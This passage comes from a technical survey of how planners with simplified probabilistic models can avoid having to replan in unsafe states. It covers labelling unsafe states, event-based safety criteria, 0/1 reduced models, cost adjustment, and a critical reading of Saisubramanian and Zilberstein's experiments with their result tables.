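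If the designer marks the broken vase only as unsafe for replanning, the robot may still break the vase and carry on, as long as it has its next action ready. The broken vase belongs among the states that are unsafe to visit, as does the state in which the racing car can no longer avoid the wall.

Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, explicitly allow an agent to cross states in which it is not allowed to replan. Their underwater vehicle collects samples where ships pass, and a ship that moves onto its cell destroys it. When the vehicle can reach its samples only by crossing a ship's path, it decides its moves before crossing and replans on the other side.

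### Labels from a person and labels from analysis

The simplest way to identify unsafe states is to ask a person. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's work, $D(s)$ is a label "prescribed by a human". A person can mark a state as unsafe for any reason, including one the planner's model leaves out, such as the irritation of people stuck behind a robot. But the person may not mark the right states.

An alternative is to calculate which states are dangerous. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, start from a list of fail states, such as a car that has hit a wall. They call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid the fail states from there. Their calculation gives each fail state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly updates the states that are not fail states:

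$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \max_{s' \in \theta(s,a)} V(s')$$

Here $\theta(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum is the value of an action's worst possible outcome, and the minimum selects the action whose worst outcome is best. A state ends up with value 1 if each of its actions could lead to a state with value 1.

One way to find the unsafe states in a large problem is to work backwards from the fail states. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the problem, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states to work through. An earlier method, TarjanSafe, searches forwards and often needs to examine only a few states, but its running time can grow exponentially. Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, starts with a policy and changes it as little as possible when it finds unsafe states. It was about as fast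 as TarjanSafe on the problems that suit TarjanSafe, and its running time is polynomial even in the worst case.

If the street is a fail state in the pavement example, this analysis classes the corner and the lamp-post as unsafe too, because the robot could slide from either place at either speed. The analysis ignores probabilities, so it makes no distinction between a 2% risk and a certainty. If the designer lists collisions as fail states instead, no state is unsafe, because the small model contains no cars. The method is better suited to deciding which states are unsafe to visit than where the robot may stop to replan.

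It may also be easier to prove that states are safe than to find every dead end. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) studies problems in which each action has only one possible outcome. In these problems, a state is safe if at least one of its successors is safe, but it is a dead end only if all of its successors are dead ends. Proving safety can still require more search where few states are safe. In a simulated airspace where aircraft fly faster at higher altitudes, 95% of states at altitude 3 were safe, and a successful proof examined an average of four states. At altitude 19, only 6% were safe, and a successful proof examined an average of 68.

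### Can outside events ruin the state?

Whether an agent can afford to stop depends on what might happen while it does nothing. Chrpa and colleagues build their criterion on this. They separate the agent's actions from events, which are changes that can occur without the agent, and define a state as safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end:

$$\text{safe}(s) \iff \text{there is no sequence } e_1, \dots, e_k \text{ of events that leads from } s \text{ to a dead end}$$

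One test problem is a grid of solid and shrinking platforms. A large shrinking platform can become medium, then small, and then disappear, which kills any agent standing on it. An agent on a large platform can still walk to a solid one and reach its goal, so the state is not a dead end. It is still unsafe, because these three events would lead to a dead end.

Chrpa and colleagues credit the idea of safe states to *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018). That paper uses a test supplied by the user to identify states from which the agent can probably reach a goal, and its definition does not mention events. In a simulated crossing, the safe states are bunkers that moving obstacles bounce off, and on a racetrack they are states in which the car has stopped. The paper's strongest proofs also assume that the agent can remain in any safe state indefinitely.

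To use the event criterion in a stochastic shortest path problem, the designer has to add the missing events, for example by making passing cars an outcome of a "wait" action. The robot could then safely stop in a state if waiting there, however long, could never lead to a dead end.

The table applies a person's judgment and the two calculated criteria to five states.

| State | Person's label for replanning | Dead end? | Event criterion |
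|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the street, with the ramp within reach | Unsafe | No | Unsafe if the model includes cars that can wreck the robot |
| Agent on a large shrinking platform | Unsafe, if the person knows that it shrinks | No | Unsafe |
| Racing car too fast to avoid a wall | Unsafe | Yes | Unsafe |
| Robot in a doorway | Unsafe, if the person objects to the blockage | No | Safe |
| Electric car with just enough time left to charge | Unsafe | No | Unsafe if the model treats passing time as an event |

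A search for dead ends identifies only the racing car, when it is already too late to reach the goal. The event criterion also identifies the platform and, with a suitable model, the street and the electric car. Neither method identifies the doorway, because both test only whether the agent can still reach its own goal. A robot that blocks an exit for an hour can still reach its goal afterwards, so the planner will rule this out only if a person has labelled the state unsafe or added a fail state.

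The event criterion can also be too strict, because it puts no limit on the number of events. A large platform takes three steps to disappear, so an agent that needs one step to plan could safely plan there, but the platform still counts as unsafe under the definition. If passing time counts as an event, every state before a deadline becomes unsafe, even a week before it. A designer could avoid both problems by considering only the events that might occur within the planner's longest likely computing time.

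### Writing the labels as features

A billion states are too many to label one at a time, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write $D(\vec{f})$, where $\vec{f}$ is a list of features that characterise the risky states. For the pavement robot, one feature might be enough, since a state is risky if the robot is on the road. Chrpa and colleagues suggest describing the safe states instead, with a formula that lists alternative sets of conditions. A robot might be allowed to replan if it is on the pavement and not in a doorway, or if it is at its charging station.

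In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein chose these features:

| Problem | Source of uncertainty | Features used to estimate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car that buys and sells power while parked | When the owner will leave, and how charging and discharging turn out | Time left before departure; whether it is a peak hour; whether there is enough charge to sell |
| Racetrack | A 0.10 chance of slipping and a 0.20 chance of a random change to the intended acceleration | Whether the next state is a wall, a pothole or the goal; whether it is farther from the goal |
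| Sailing | Changes in the wind | Angle between the boat's intended direction and the wind; whether the next state is farther from the goal |

All three sets of features use one-step lookahead, which means that the agent considers what could happen on its next move but not beyond.

Some of these features have little to do with whether a pause is dangerous. A boat moving away from its goal is losing time, but its crew could still stop to replan. Peak hours affect what the electric car earns or pays, but the car is equally safe in its parking space at any hour. The features identify states where things are going badly, so results based on them show how well a planner prepares for setbacks in general, but are weaker evidence about states where a pause would cause harm.

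One-step lookahead can also detect a danger too late to avoid it. Suppose a racing car is travelling four cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it brakes before every move, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. If a wall blocks the whole track at the sixth cell, a crash is certain. But the next move can take the car at most five cells, so none of the possible next states is a crash. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues handle this with a second estimate, the number of steps to the nearest safe state. For the racing car, this is its speed along its faster axis, since it needs that many steps to stop.

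### How labels go wrong

Zhang and colleagues observe that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to specify everything, and may assume that the agent has common sense. If they forget to label a state, the default determines whether the agent may replan there. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that the agent should replan only in states the user has approved, which would rule out replanning in an unlabelled state. However, their definition uses features of the risky states, so the agent may stop to replan wherever nobody has marked a risk. For a robot near traffic, a list of approved places is safer, because forgetting a place then leads to extra planning time instead of a collision.

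A strict default causes problems if the list of safe states is short. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* warns that if very few states count as safe, any algorithm will struggle to stay safe and still make progress. In the method of Chrpa and colleagues, an agent that finds no reliable route to the next safe state waits where it is, possibly forever. The planner also loses the benefit of its reduced model. For example, if a user objects to the robot stopping anywhere that people walk, the robot can't stop to replan anywhere on the pavement, so the planner needs an action for every state the robot might reach there.

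Other labels depend on something the agent cannot observe. The electric car's risk depends on the time left before departure, but owners often don't announce when they will leave. In the experiments, they announced their departure with probability 0.2 between four and six hours after parking, and with probability 0.05 at other times. Without an announcement, the car plans for the maximum parking time, so it may classify its state as safe when its owner is already walking back. Waymo's cars also lacked information during the blackout. They could detect individual dark signals, and the company is now giving them information about regional outages so they can proceed more decisively.

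The Waymo case also shows that a label may fail when many agents follow the same rule. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. One car waiting briefly at a junction may do little harm, but a label based only on that car's surroundings does not account for hundreds of other requests in the queue.

Finally, "user" may mean someone who never uses the agent. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers chose the risk features. Chrpa and colleagues expect the experts who write the planning model to specify the safe states. These experts probably know more than an owner about stopping distances or ships' routes, but they are less likely to know that a doorway is the only way out of an office, or that an owner needs the car at noon on Thursdays. It would make sense for engineers to mark physical dangers and for the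 people who live or work around the agent to add places where it would be in their way.

### Learning the labels from people

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggested two ways to reduce the work of labelling. A program could use sampled runs to learn which features predict risk, or a small number of human demonstrations to learn which states are risky for replanning. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* discusses a related idea, learning about side effects from user feedback.

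Ordinary demonstrations provide weak evidence about where an agent can safely stop to replan. Someone who walks down a pavement without stopping has not shown that stopping there would be wrong. A lost pedestrian who moves to the side before looking at a map provides much better evidence, because observers can see where the pedestrian chose to think. Demonstrations for this purpose should therefore include interruptions that force the person to work out a new route.

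People can also correct the agent while it runs. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies an emergency stop that a supervisor presses when something bad happens. An agent that learns only to avoid this stop can fail to do its task. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and the lander learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's method also penalises departures from an earlier policy that contains some knowledge of the task, and the lander trained with it did land.

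A robot learning where to pause could make the same mistake by never leaving its charging station. Pronovost and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that an action may draw no intervention and still lead to a state where one is unavoidable. If the learner marks only the moment of the intervention, it will miss the earlier states where the agent could still have prepared. Slow human reactions make this worse, because the robot may have moved to a later state by the time the supervisor responds.

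An emergency stop is an ambiguous signal. A person might press it because the robot should never have entered the street, or because it should not have stopped there, and pressing it leaves the robot standing in traffic. A "keep moving" button that is active only while the robot is replanning would give a clearer label for $D(s)$.

Some labels may not need a person. Pan and colleagues had a slow model study a faster model's failures between games, test corrections in paused copies of the game and write rules based on features the faster model could observe. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19. A designer with a good simulator could similarly test pauses by placing the agent in a state, running the simulation for as long as the planner usually takes and recording any harm. This would detect the danger from passing cars, but it would detect the problem with blocking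 a doorway only if someone had programmed the simulator to include people's objections to it.

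## Planning in full detail near unsafe states

Once someone has labelled the unsafe states, the designer can restore the missing outcomes where they matter and keep the model simple elsewhere. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein considered two other remedies. Planning with the full model prevents every unsafe replan but loses the time that a reduced model saves. Penalising a reduced model for each risky outcome it leaves out helps only if a program then searches the possible reduced models for one with a low penalty, and there are usually far too many to search. Their own method estimates which states are likely to lead to danger and keeps all the outcomes there.

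### A rule for each state and action

*Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) introduced the framework behind this method. Earlier reduced models applied one rule to the whole problem, such as "keep the most likely outcome". In the paper's example, a robot moving through a building may plan well with a simple model in open areas but may need a more detailed one in a narrow corridor.

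The framework calls such a rule an outcome selection principle. It decides how many outcomes to keep for an action in a given state, and which ones. A portfolio $Z = \{\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k\}$ is a collection of at least two of these rules, and a model selector $\Phi$ assigns one of them to every pair of a state and an action. The transition function of the reduced model is then

$$T'(s,a,s') = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s,a,s')$$

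where the right-hand side is the probability of reaching $s'$ under the rule that the selector chose for that pair. The selector might keep one outcome of "go fast" in the middle of a park and all the outcomes of the same action beside a road. The result is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so any planner for such problems can solve it. The older reduced models are the special case in which the selector always picks the same rule.

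Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the simplest version, the 0/1 reduced model, in which the selector keeps either one outcome or all of them. Their portfolio consists of most-likely-outcome determinization and the full model.

Both papers point out that if the original problem has a proper policy, some 0/1 reduced model lets the agent reach the goal with probability 1. This is a weak result, because the full model is a 0/1 reduced model with every pair set to "all". The practical question is how few pairs can have that setting while still keeping the agent safe.

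### Why the detail belongs before the danger

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein reject what they call the straightforward approach, which is to use the full model in the risky states themselves, because it does not minimise the side effects.

The small pavement problem shows why. Suppose the designer keeps every outcome of actions taken in the street, but only one outcome of each action taken elsewhere. In this model, going fast or slow from the corner always leads to the lamp-post, and from there the robot reaches the door. No action leads to the street, so a planner that searches from the start never examines it, however detailed the model is there. If the robot slides into the street, it has no planned action and must replan in traffic.

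If the designer instead keeps all outcomes at the corner and the lamp-post, the street becomes a possible result of moving along the pavement. The planner must then choose an action for the street to complete its policy, so the robot heads for the ramp as soon as it slides.

A planner also needs to model a dangerous state in full detail if that state can lead to another dangerous one. For example, a robot that has slid into the near lane of a two-lane road might skid into the far lane while trying to get back. If the model includes the first slide but not the second, the robot has an action for the near lane but none for the far lane.

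### Estimating which states lead to danger

The 2019 method decides where to use full detail by solving small samples of the problem:

1. Take a random walk through the problem, stopping after a fixed number of steps. The states on and around the walk form a smaller problem. Small problems of the same kind can serve instead.
2. Solve each small problem with LAO*, a search algorithm that Hansen and Zilberstein published in 2001. It starts with the initial state, examines only the states that its best policy so far can reach, and revises the policy as it learns more about their costs. It can handle policies that revisit a state, as when the robot slides and returns to the corner.
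3. Identify the risky states by their features, and compute the probability of reaching them.
4. Keep all outcomes in every state from which this probability is at least 0.25. Keep only the most likely outcome of each action in all other states.
5. Solve the resulting 0/1 reduced model and carry out its policy, replanning if the agent still reaches a state without an action.

The designer can lower the threshold to protect more states or raise it to save more time. More samples and longer walks make the estimates more accurate, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used only thirty samples in their experiments and do not report the length of the walks. Thirty walks can easily miss a rare danger. If each walk has a 2% chance of coming across a particular risky state, all thirty miss it with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

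### What an exhaustive choice would cost

The sampling is a shortcut. In principle, the selector could evaluate every rule for every state and action and pick the best. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that for a 0/1 reduced model this takes at most

$$O(|A|\,|S|^2\,\tau_{\max})$$

time, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\tau_{\max}$ the longest time needed to evaluate a rule. There are $|S||A|$ pairs. A portfolio may contain thousands of rules, but those that keep one outcome can only ever pick one of the $|S|$ states, and the only alternative is to keep everything. At most $|S|+1$ rules therefore give different results for a pair, and multiplying this by the number of pairs gives the bound.

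The bound shows that adding rules to the portfolio does not make the worst case slower. For general portfolios, where a rule may keep any subset of outcomes, the 2018 paper gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states.

Even the smaller bound is impractical for large problems. Assuming four actions, an office robot with 400 states would need about 640,000 evaluations, which is manageable, but a problem with a billion states would need about 4 × 10¹⁸. One sweep of value iteration over the full model also takes time proportional to $|A||S|^2$ in the worst case, so choosing the rules this way could take as long as solving the problem they were meant to simplify.

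The bound also counts each pair separately, although the best rule for one pair may depend on the rules for others. The small pavement problem has four pairs with more than one outcome (two speeds in two places), so this two-rule portfolio gives 2⁴ = 16 possible 0/1 models. With twenty such pairs, it would give more than a million.

### A longer walk for the pavement robot

A longer version of the pavement example shows what full detail changes. The trip is invented, and the chance of a slide is again 0.1 on each fast move and 0.02 on each slow one. The robot can cover the distance in 10 fast moves or 20 slow ones, and each move costs 1. If it slides, getting back to the pavement costs $c$, and it rejoins the pavement at the point where the move would have taken it. The chance of at least one slide is

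$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65 \quad\text{at high speed}, \qquad 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33 \quad\text{at low speed.}$$

On average the robot slides once per trip at high speed and 0.4 times at low speed. The expected costs are therefore $10 + c$ and $20 + 0.4c$.

| Cost of getting back ($c$) | Expected cost at high speed | Expected cost at low speed | Best speed | Chance of at least one slide at that speed |
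|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 22 | High | 65% |
| 12 | 22 | 24.8 | High | 65% |
| 30 | 40 | 32 | Low | 33% |

A planner using the most-likely-outcome determinization predicts a cost of 10 at high speed and 20 at low speed, whatever $c$ is, so it always chooses high speed. On average, the robot then has to replan in the street once per trip.

With all outcomes included and $c = 5$, the planner also chooses high speed. The robot slides as often as before, but the slides are less dangerous because it now has an action ready each time, and the number of unsafe replans falls from one per trip to zero. When $c = 30$, the same planner chooses low speed because it can now account for the cost of sliding.

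The two speeds have the same cost at $c = 16.7$. If getting back costs only 5 but the designer wants the robot to go slowly, adding a penalty of 12 per slide is just enough. The designer has to base that penalty on the harm a slide might do to the robot and to people, which the time spent driving back to the kerb does not measure.

### When a danger is missing from one option

A planner may prefer an action because the model leaves out its danger. For example, if $c = 12$, the selector might keep the slide for high speed but drop it for low speed because a probability of 0.02 seems too small to matter. The planner then compares a cost of 22 for high speed with 20 for low speed and chooses low speed. The real cost is 24.8, and the robot has to replan in the street 0.4 times per trip. If the model had included both slides, the planner would have chosen high speed at a cost of 22, and the robot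 would never have replanned in the street.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein avoid this mistake by applying the threshold to states, so that all actions in a state get the same treatment. The mistake can still happen between states. If the estimated risk is 0.3 on one street and 0.2 on another, the threshold of 0.25 keeps slides in the model for the first street and removes them for the second. The planner then treats the second street as free of danger and may send the robot along it for that reason.

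### What a threshold of 0.25 leaves out

Whether a danger reaches the threshold depends on how many moves ahead the estimate looks. At high speed, the chance of a slide is 0.1 per move, 0.19 over two moves and 0.27 over three, so it reaches the threshold only if the walks cover at least three moves. At low speed, the chance is 0.246 over fourteen moves and 0.261 over fifteen, so the selector would treat a slow robot as safe if the walks covered fewer than fifteen moves.

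Longer walks do not entirely solve the problem, because the estimate also depends on what the robot does. Suppose that $c = 30$, so that the best policy is to go slowly all the way, and that the selector estimates the risk under this policy from the current state to the goal. The chance of a slide is 33% at the start and falls below 25% when fourteen slow moves remain, so the selector keeps slides in the model for the first six moves and drops them for the rest of the trip. But without slides in the model, the best policy is to go fast, so the planner covers the remaining distance in seven fast moves. The chance of sliding during those moves is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, and the robot has no action planned for a slide.

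In this example, the threshold reduces the average number of unsafe replans only from 1 to 0.7. The average cost is 37.6, compared with 32 for the full model and 40 for the determinization. The failure comes from measuring the risk under one policy and then choosing another. A designer can detect it by measuring the risk again under the new policy, and can correct it by restoring the missing slides before the robot sets off.

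### Changing the costs instead of the outcomes

The 2018 paper also proposes a way to make the planner cautious without putting the missing outcomes back. Its technique, called cost adjustment, replaces the cost of each action in the reduced model with

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected cost, in the full model, of taking action $a$ now and following the best policy afterwards. The sum is the expected remaining cost in the reduced model. The difference between them includes whatever the reduced model left out.

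In the small pavement problem, where getting back to the ramp costs 20, the costs change as follows.

| State | Action | Original cost | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Fast | 1 | 3.24 |
| Corner | Slow | 2 | 2.45 |
| Lamp-post | Fast | 1 | 3.49 |
| Lamp-post | Slow | 2 | 2.50 |

High speed now has the higher cost in both places, so a deterministic planner chooses low speed twice. It predicts a total cost of 4.95, the same as the full model. Saisubramanian and colleagues state without proof that exact adjustment always leads to the best action, as long as the agent can still reach the goal in the reduced model.

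However, the street is still missing from the model, so a robot that slides has no planned action. Cost adjustment makes the robot less likely to slide, and planning in full detail gives it an action if it does. The 2018 paper combined the two methods on a sailing problem and obtained almost the lowest possible cost in most cases.

Exact adjustment requires the values $V^*$, which come from solving the full problem, so in practice a program estimates the adjustments from sample problems and state features. The adjusted cost can also be negative if the reduced model keeps an unusually bad outcome. For example, if the model kept only the slide when the robot goes slowly from the lamp-post, the adjusted cost would be 2.50 − 24.95 = −22.45. A stochastic shortest path problem requires positive costs, so planners that rely on positive costs may not work correctly.

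### When replanning is strictly safe

A designer who wants a guarantee can replace the threshold with a stricter rule. Two conditions are enough:

1. If any outcome of an action in a state is unsafe for replanning, the reduced model keeps all the outcomes of that action in that state.
2. The policy gives an action in every state, other than a goal, that the agent can reach by following it in the reduced model.

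To see why, suppose the agent follows its policy from state $s$, takes action $a$ and lands in a state $s'$ that the policy does not cover. If the model had kept $s'$ as an outcome, the agent could have reached it in the reduced model, and by the second condition the policy would cover it. So the model dropped $s'$. By the first condition, the model drops outcomes only where none of them is unsafe, so $s'$ is safe for replanning. The agent computes a new policy there with the same kind of model, and the argument applies again. If the agent also makes its first plan in a safe state, it never has to replan in an unsafe one.

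Under the earlier definition, the first condition makes the set $\text{NSE}(M')$ empty. LAO* meets the second condition if it runs to completion, because it continues until its policy covers every state the policy can reach. If a designer stops the search early to save time, the guarantee may no longer hold.

The guarantee depends on a correct full model and correct labels. If the model leaves out the possibility that the robot slides, or the street isn't labelled unsafe, the robot may still have to replan in traffic. The conditions also don't ensure that the agent reaches its goal. It might end up in an approved state where it can wait safely but from which no plan leads to the goal.

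The conditions are also stricter than necessary. The model could keep an action's unsafe outcomes and its most likely one, and drop the rest. The same proof works because every dropped outcome is safe. But rescaling the remaining probabilities overstates the risk. If a move succeeds with probability 0.5, causes a slide with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to harmless mishaps, a model that drops the mishaps raises the chance of a slide to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The planner will be more cautious than it should be.

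A planner can apply the strict rule without listing every state in advance. Each time it reaches a new state during the search, it generates the possible outcomes of each action and checks their labels. If any outcome is unsafe, it keeps them all; otherwise it keeps only the most likely one. The extra work depends on how common unsafe outcomes are. If a robot travels mostly through a park and only briefly beside a road, nearly all of the model remains simple. If the whole route runs beside a road, every move can lead to a slide, and the planner uses the full model for the entire trip.

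With the threshold, the designer gives up this guarantee for speed. A different kind of threshold would at least limit the damage. If the outcomes that the model drops never add up to more than a probability $\varepsilon$ of landing somewhere unsafe on any one move, then

$$\text{expected unsafe replans per trip} \;\le\; \varepsilon \times \text{expected number of moves}$$

$\varepsilon$ can be no larger than 0.0005 if at most one in a hundred trips of 20 moves is to include an unsafe replan. The robot's 0.02 chance of sliding at low speed is forty times that. The 0.25 threshold doesn't limit the risk over a whole trip. It applies separately to each state's chance of reaching danger over several steps, and these chances can add up over a long trip.

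### The 2019 experiments

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the 0/1 reduced model on three kinds of problem. In the first, an electric car decides every half hour whether to charge, sell power back to the grid or do nothing, and it should have the charge its owner wants by the time the owner leaves. The researchers chose 25 cases from four months of charging records at an American university, extended the parking time to as much as eight hours, and ran the cases with four reward functions. For the other two kinds, they used six racetracks and six sailing courses, with the sailing goal in either the opposite corner or the middle of the grid.

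They compared the 0/1 model with two others: the most-likely-outcome determinization and a model they call M02, which keeps two outcomes of every action throughout the problem. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) describes the naming scheme, in which one number is how many outcomes a model fully accounts for and the other is how many unexpected outcomes beyond those it allows for, which is zero in M02. They solved the deterministic problems with A*, a standard search algorithm, and the others with LAO*. They used full detail wherever the estimated chance of reaching a risky state was at least 0.25, and averaged each result over 100 simulated trials.

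The main measure was the number of risky states in which the agent found itself without an action.

| Problem | 0/1 model | Two outcomes | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car, reward function 1 | 0 | 7.16 | 12.91 |
| Electric car, reward function 2 | 0 | 6.60 | 11.88 |
| Electric car, reward function 3 | 0 | 8.24 | 19.42 |
| Electric car, reward function 4 | 0 | 12.09 | 19.90 |
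| Racetrack Square-3 | 0.20 | 0 | 20.80 |
| Racetrack Square-4 | 7.20 | 10.73 | 21.90 |
| Racetrack Square-5 | 9.03 | 16.30 | 21.20 |
| Racetrack Ring-3 | 0 | 0 | 23.40 |
| Racetrack Ring-5 | 17.00 | 11.58 | 26.20 |
| Racetrack Ring-6 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 28.00 |
| Sailing, size 20, corner | 0 | 30.26 | 51.4 |
| Sailing, size 40, corner | 9.88 | 15.98 | 13.51 |
| Sailing, size 80, corner | 13.25 | 16.7 | 50.3 |
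| Sailing, size 20, middle | 0.12 | 14.82 | 50.09 |
| Sailing, size 40, middle | 1.11 | 33.15 | 9.59 |
| Sailing, size 80, middle | 0 | 11.61 | 52.9 |

The 0/1 model had fewer unsafe replans than the determinization on every problem. It also had fewer than the two-outcome model on thirteen of the sixteen problems, and the two tied at zero on Ring-3. The two-outcome model had slightly fewer on Square-3 and far fewer on Ring-5. This may be because the two-outcome model keeps an extra outcome in every state, while the 0/1 model keeps none where the estimated risk is below the threshold. But the extra outcome can also be the wrong one, and on both sailing courses of size 40, the two-outcome model had more unsafe replans than the determinization.

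The electric-car figures are hard to interpret. A car parked for eight hours makes only sixteen half-hourly decisions, so it cannot replan 19.90 times in one stay. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that they aggregated these results over the 25 cases. If that means they summed them, 19.90 is about 0.8 unsafe replans per stay, and the drop to zero is smaller than it looks.

The 0/1 model left unsafe replans on nine of the sixteen problems, including 17 per trial on Ring-5. The strict rule would have left none if the labels and the full model were correct. The experiments did not include that rule or any threshold other than 0.25, so they don't show how much extra time removing the remaining unsafe replans would take.

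The other two measures were the increase in cost over the best possible policy and the planning time saved compared with solving the full problem. The ranges are as follows.

| Problem | Measure | 0/1 model | Two outcomes | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | Cost increase | 5–11% | 27–48% | 28–39% |
| Electric car | Time saved | 21–46% | 16–29% | 31–56% |
| Racetrack | Cost increase | 0.3–17% | 6–30% | 9–58% |
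| Racetrack | Time saved | 92–99.7% | 34–99.5% | 94–99.9% |
| Sailing | Cost increase | 2–7% | 13–80% | 39–88% |
| Sailing | Time saved | 72–97% | 40–90% | 76–99.8% |

The 0/1 model's strongest result is its improvement in cost. Its cost increase was smaller than the determinization's on every problem, and smaller than the two-outcome model's on every problem except Ring-6. On Square-3, the two-outcome model avoided every unsafe replan, but its cost was still 22% above the best possible, compared with 0.3% for the 0/1 model.

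Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that their method does not significantly reduce the time savings. That is fair in comparison with solving the full problem, but the 0/1 model can be much slower than the determinization. On the smallest sailing course with a central goal, the determinization took 0.16% of the full planning time and the 0/1 model took 6.75%, about 42 times as long. The 0/1 model was faster on Square-5 and on the largest sailing course with a central goal. The times include replanning, so a model that accounts for mishaps can take longer to produce its first plan and still be faster overall.

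Readers cannot match all the results across the tables, because the table of unsafe replans includes a racetrack called Ring-3, while the table of costs and times has Ring-4 instead. The tables also don't show how much results varied between trials.

A planner can make fewer unsafe replans because it has more actions ready or because it enters fewer risky states, and the experiments do not separate these effects. The electric car's model, for instance, puts a large penalty on any state from which the car can no longer reach the required charge in time, so a planner that includes those states will try to avoid them. This is good for the owner, but it makes the counts of zero unsafe replans weaker evidence that the car was prepared for risky states.

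Two more comparisons would have made the results more informative. Comparing against a model with the same number of full-detail states, chosen at random, would show how much of the benefit comes from placing the detail near unsafe states. A model that accounts for a limited number of unexpected outcomes, wherever they occur, would have been a stronger baseline than one with two fixed outcomes.

The researchers chose the risky features themselves, so no real user approved any state for replanning. The experiments support the claim that a planner can use such labels with little computation, but they don't show whether people can supply labels good enough to make a robot safe.

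### Later work on selective detail

The same group kept working on models that are detailed in some places and simple in others. *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (Saisubramanian, 2019) aims to balance simplicity against awareness of known risks. Later that year, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein published *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning with Reduced Models*, also on this subject, at a robotics conference.

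Other researchers have used determinization to decide which states to plan for in full detail. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) introduces TAMPURA, a planner for robots that cannot observe everything they need to know for a task. TAMPURA first uses a fast deterministic planner to explore the states that seem relevant to the task, and learns how likely each outcome is in those states. It then builds a small MDP from them and solves it with a planner such as LAO*. The final policy takes risk into account, although the deterministic plans do not. It could still overlook a danger that the exploration never came across.

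Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, choose which states, instead of which outcomes, to model in full detail. Their example is a satellite that photographs points on Earth as the weather changes. The planner first merges similar states into groups, which in one case reduces 45,927 states to 672. It solves this rough version before the satellite starts work. Whenever the satellite enters a new group, the planner splits that group and other groups that seem important back into their original states, then solves the problem again.

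In that case, solving each of these mixed models took less than 1% of the time needed to solve the full problem. When the planner also expanded groups near the points to be photographed, the satellite collected nearly as much reward as under the best policy. These rules select places where the satellite can earn reward. To protect a robot from unsafe replanning, the designer would need a rule that expands the groups from which the robot could slide into danger.

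*Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) replaces such hand-written rules with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from trial and error. While the agent is running, the network decides where to add detail, using quickly computed summaries of where the rewards are and how the states connect. It does the same kind of job as the model selector, and it accounts for a policy being worth less the longer it takes to compute. It did better than a strong hand-written rule on a standard test problem.

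The satellite cannot pause while the planner works, because it moves east with every step. Nashed and colleagues therefore use the rough solution to give it a default action in every state, including states that no detailed plan has covered. The satellite takes this action if the planner exceeds its time limit or loses its connection. A default for the pavement robot would have to account for the slide, because an action chosen for the pavement may be wrong in the street.

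## Preparing plans so that the agent need not stop in an unsafe state

Planning in full detail near unsafe states depends on someone having labelled those states correctly. If unsafe states are common, it also requires most of the computation that the full model would. Pineda and Zilberstein's agent needs no labels because it plans for a limited number of unexpected outcomes, wherever they happen. It computes its next plan while it carries out the current one. Chrpa and colleagues' agent needs a description of the safe states. It replans only in those states and moves between them using short plans that outside events cannot disrupt.

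### Planning for a limited number of surprises

Pineda and Zilberstein divide each action's outcomes into main outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers at most $k$ times in a run. If no action has more than $l$ main outcomes, they call the result an $M_l^k$-reduction. The most-likely-outcome determinization is the simplest case, with $l = 1$ and $k = 0$.

The planner adds a counter $j$ to each state to record how many more exceptions the plan can absorb. The counter starts at $k$. While it is above zero, every outcome is possible with its true probability, and each exception lowers the counter by one. At zero, only the main outcomes remain, and the planner rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

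$$T'(\langle s,j\rangle, a, \langle s',j'\rangle) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } j>0,\ s' \text{ is a main outcome and } j'=j \\ T(s,a,s') & \text{if } j>0,\ s' \text{ is an exception and } j'=j-1 \\ T(s,a,s')\,/\,p_{\text{main}} & \text{if } j=0,\ s' \text{ is a main outcome and } j'=0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{main}}$ is the total probability of the main outcomes of $a$ in $s$.

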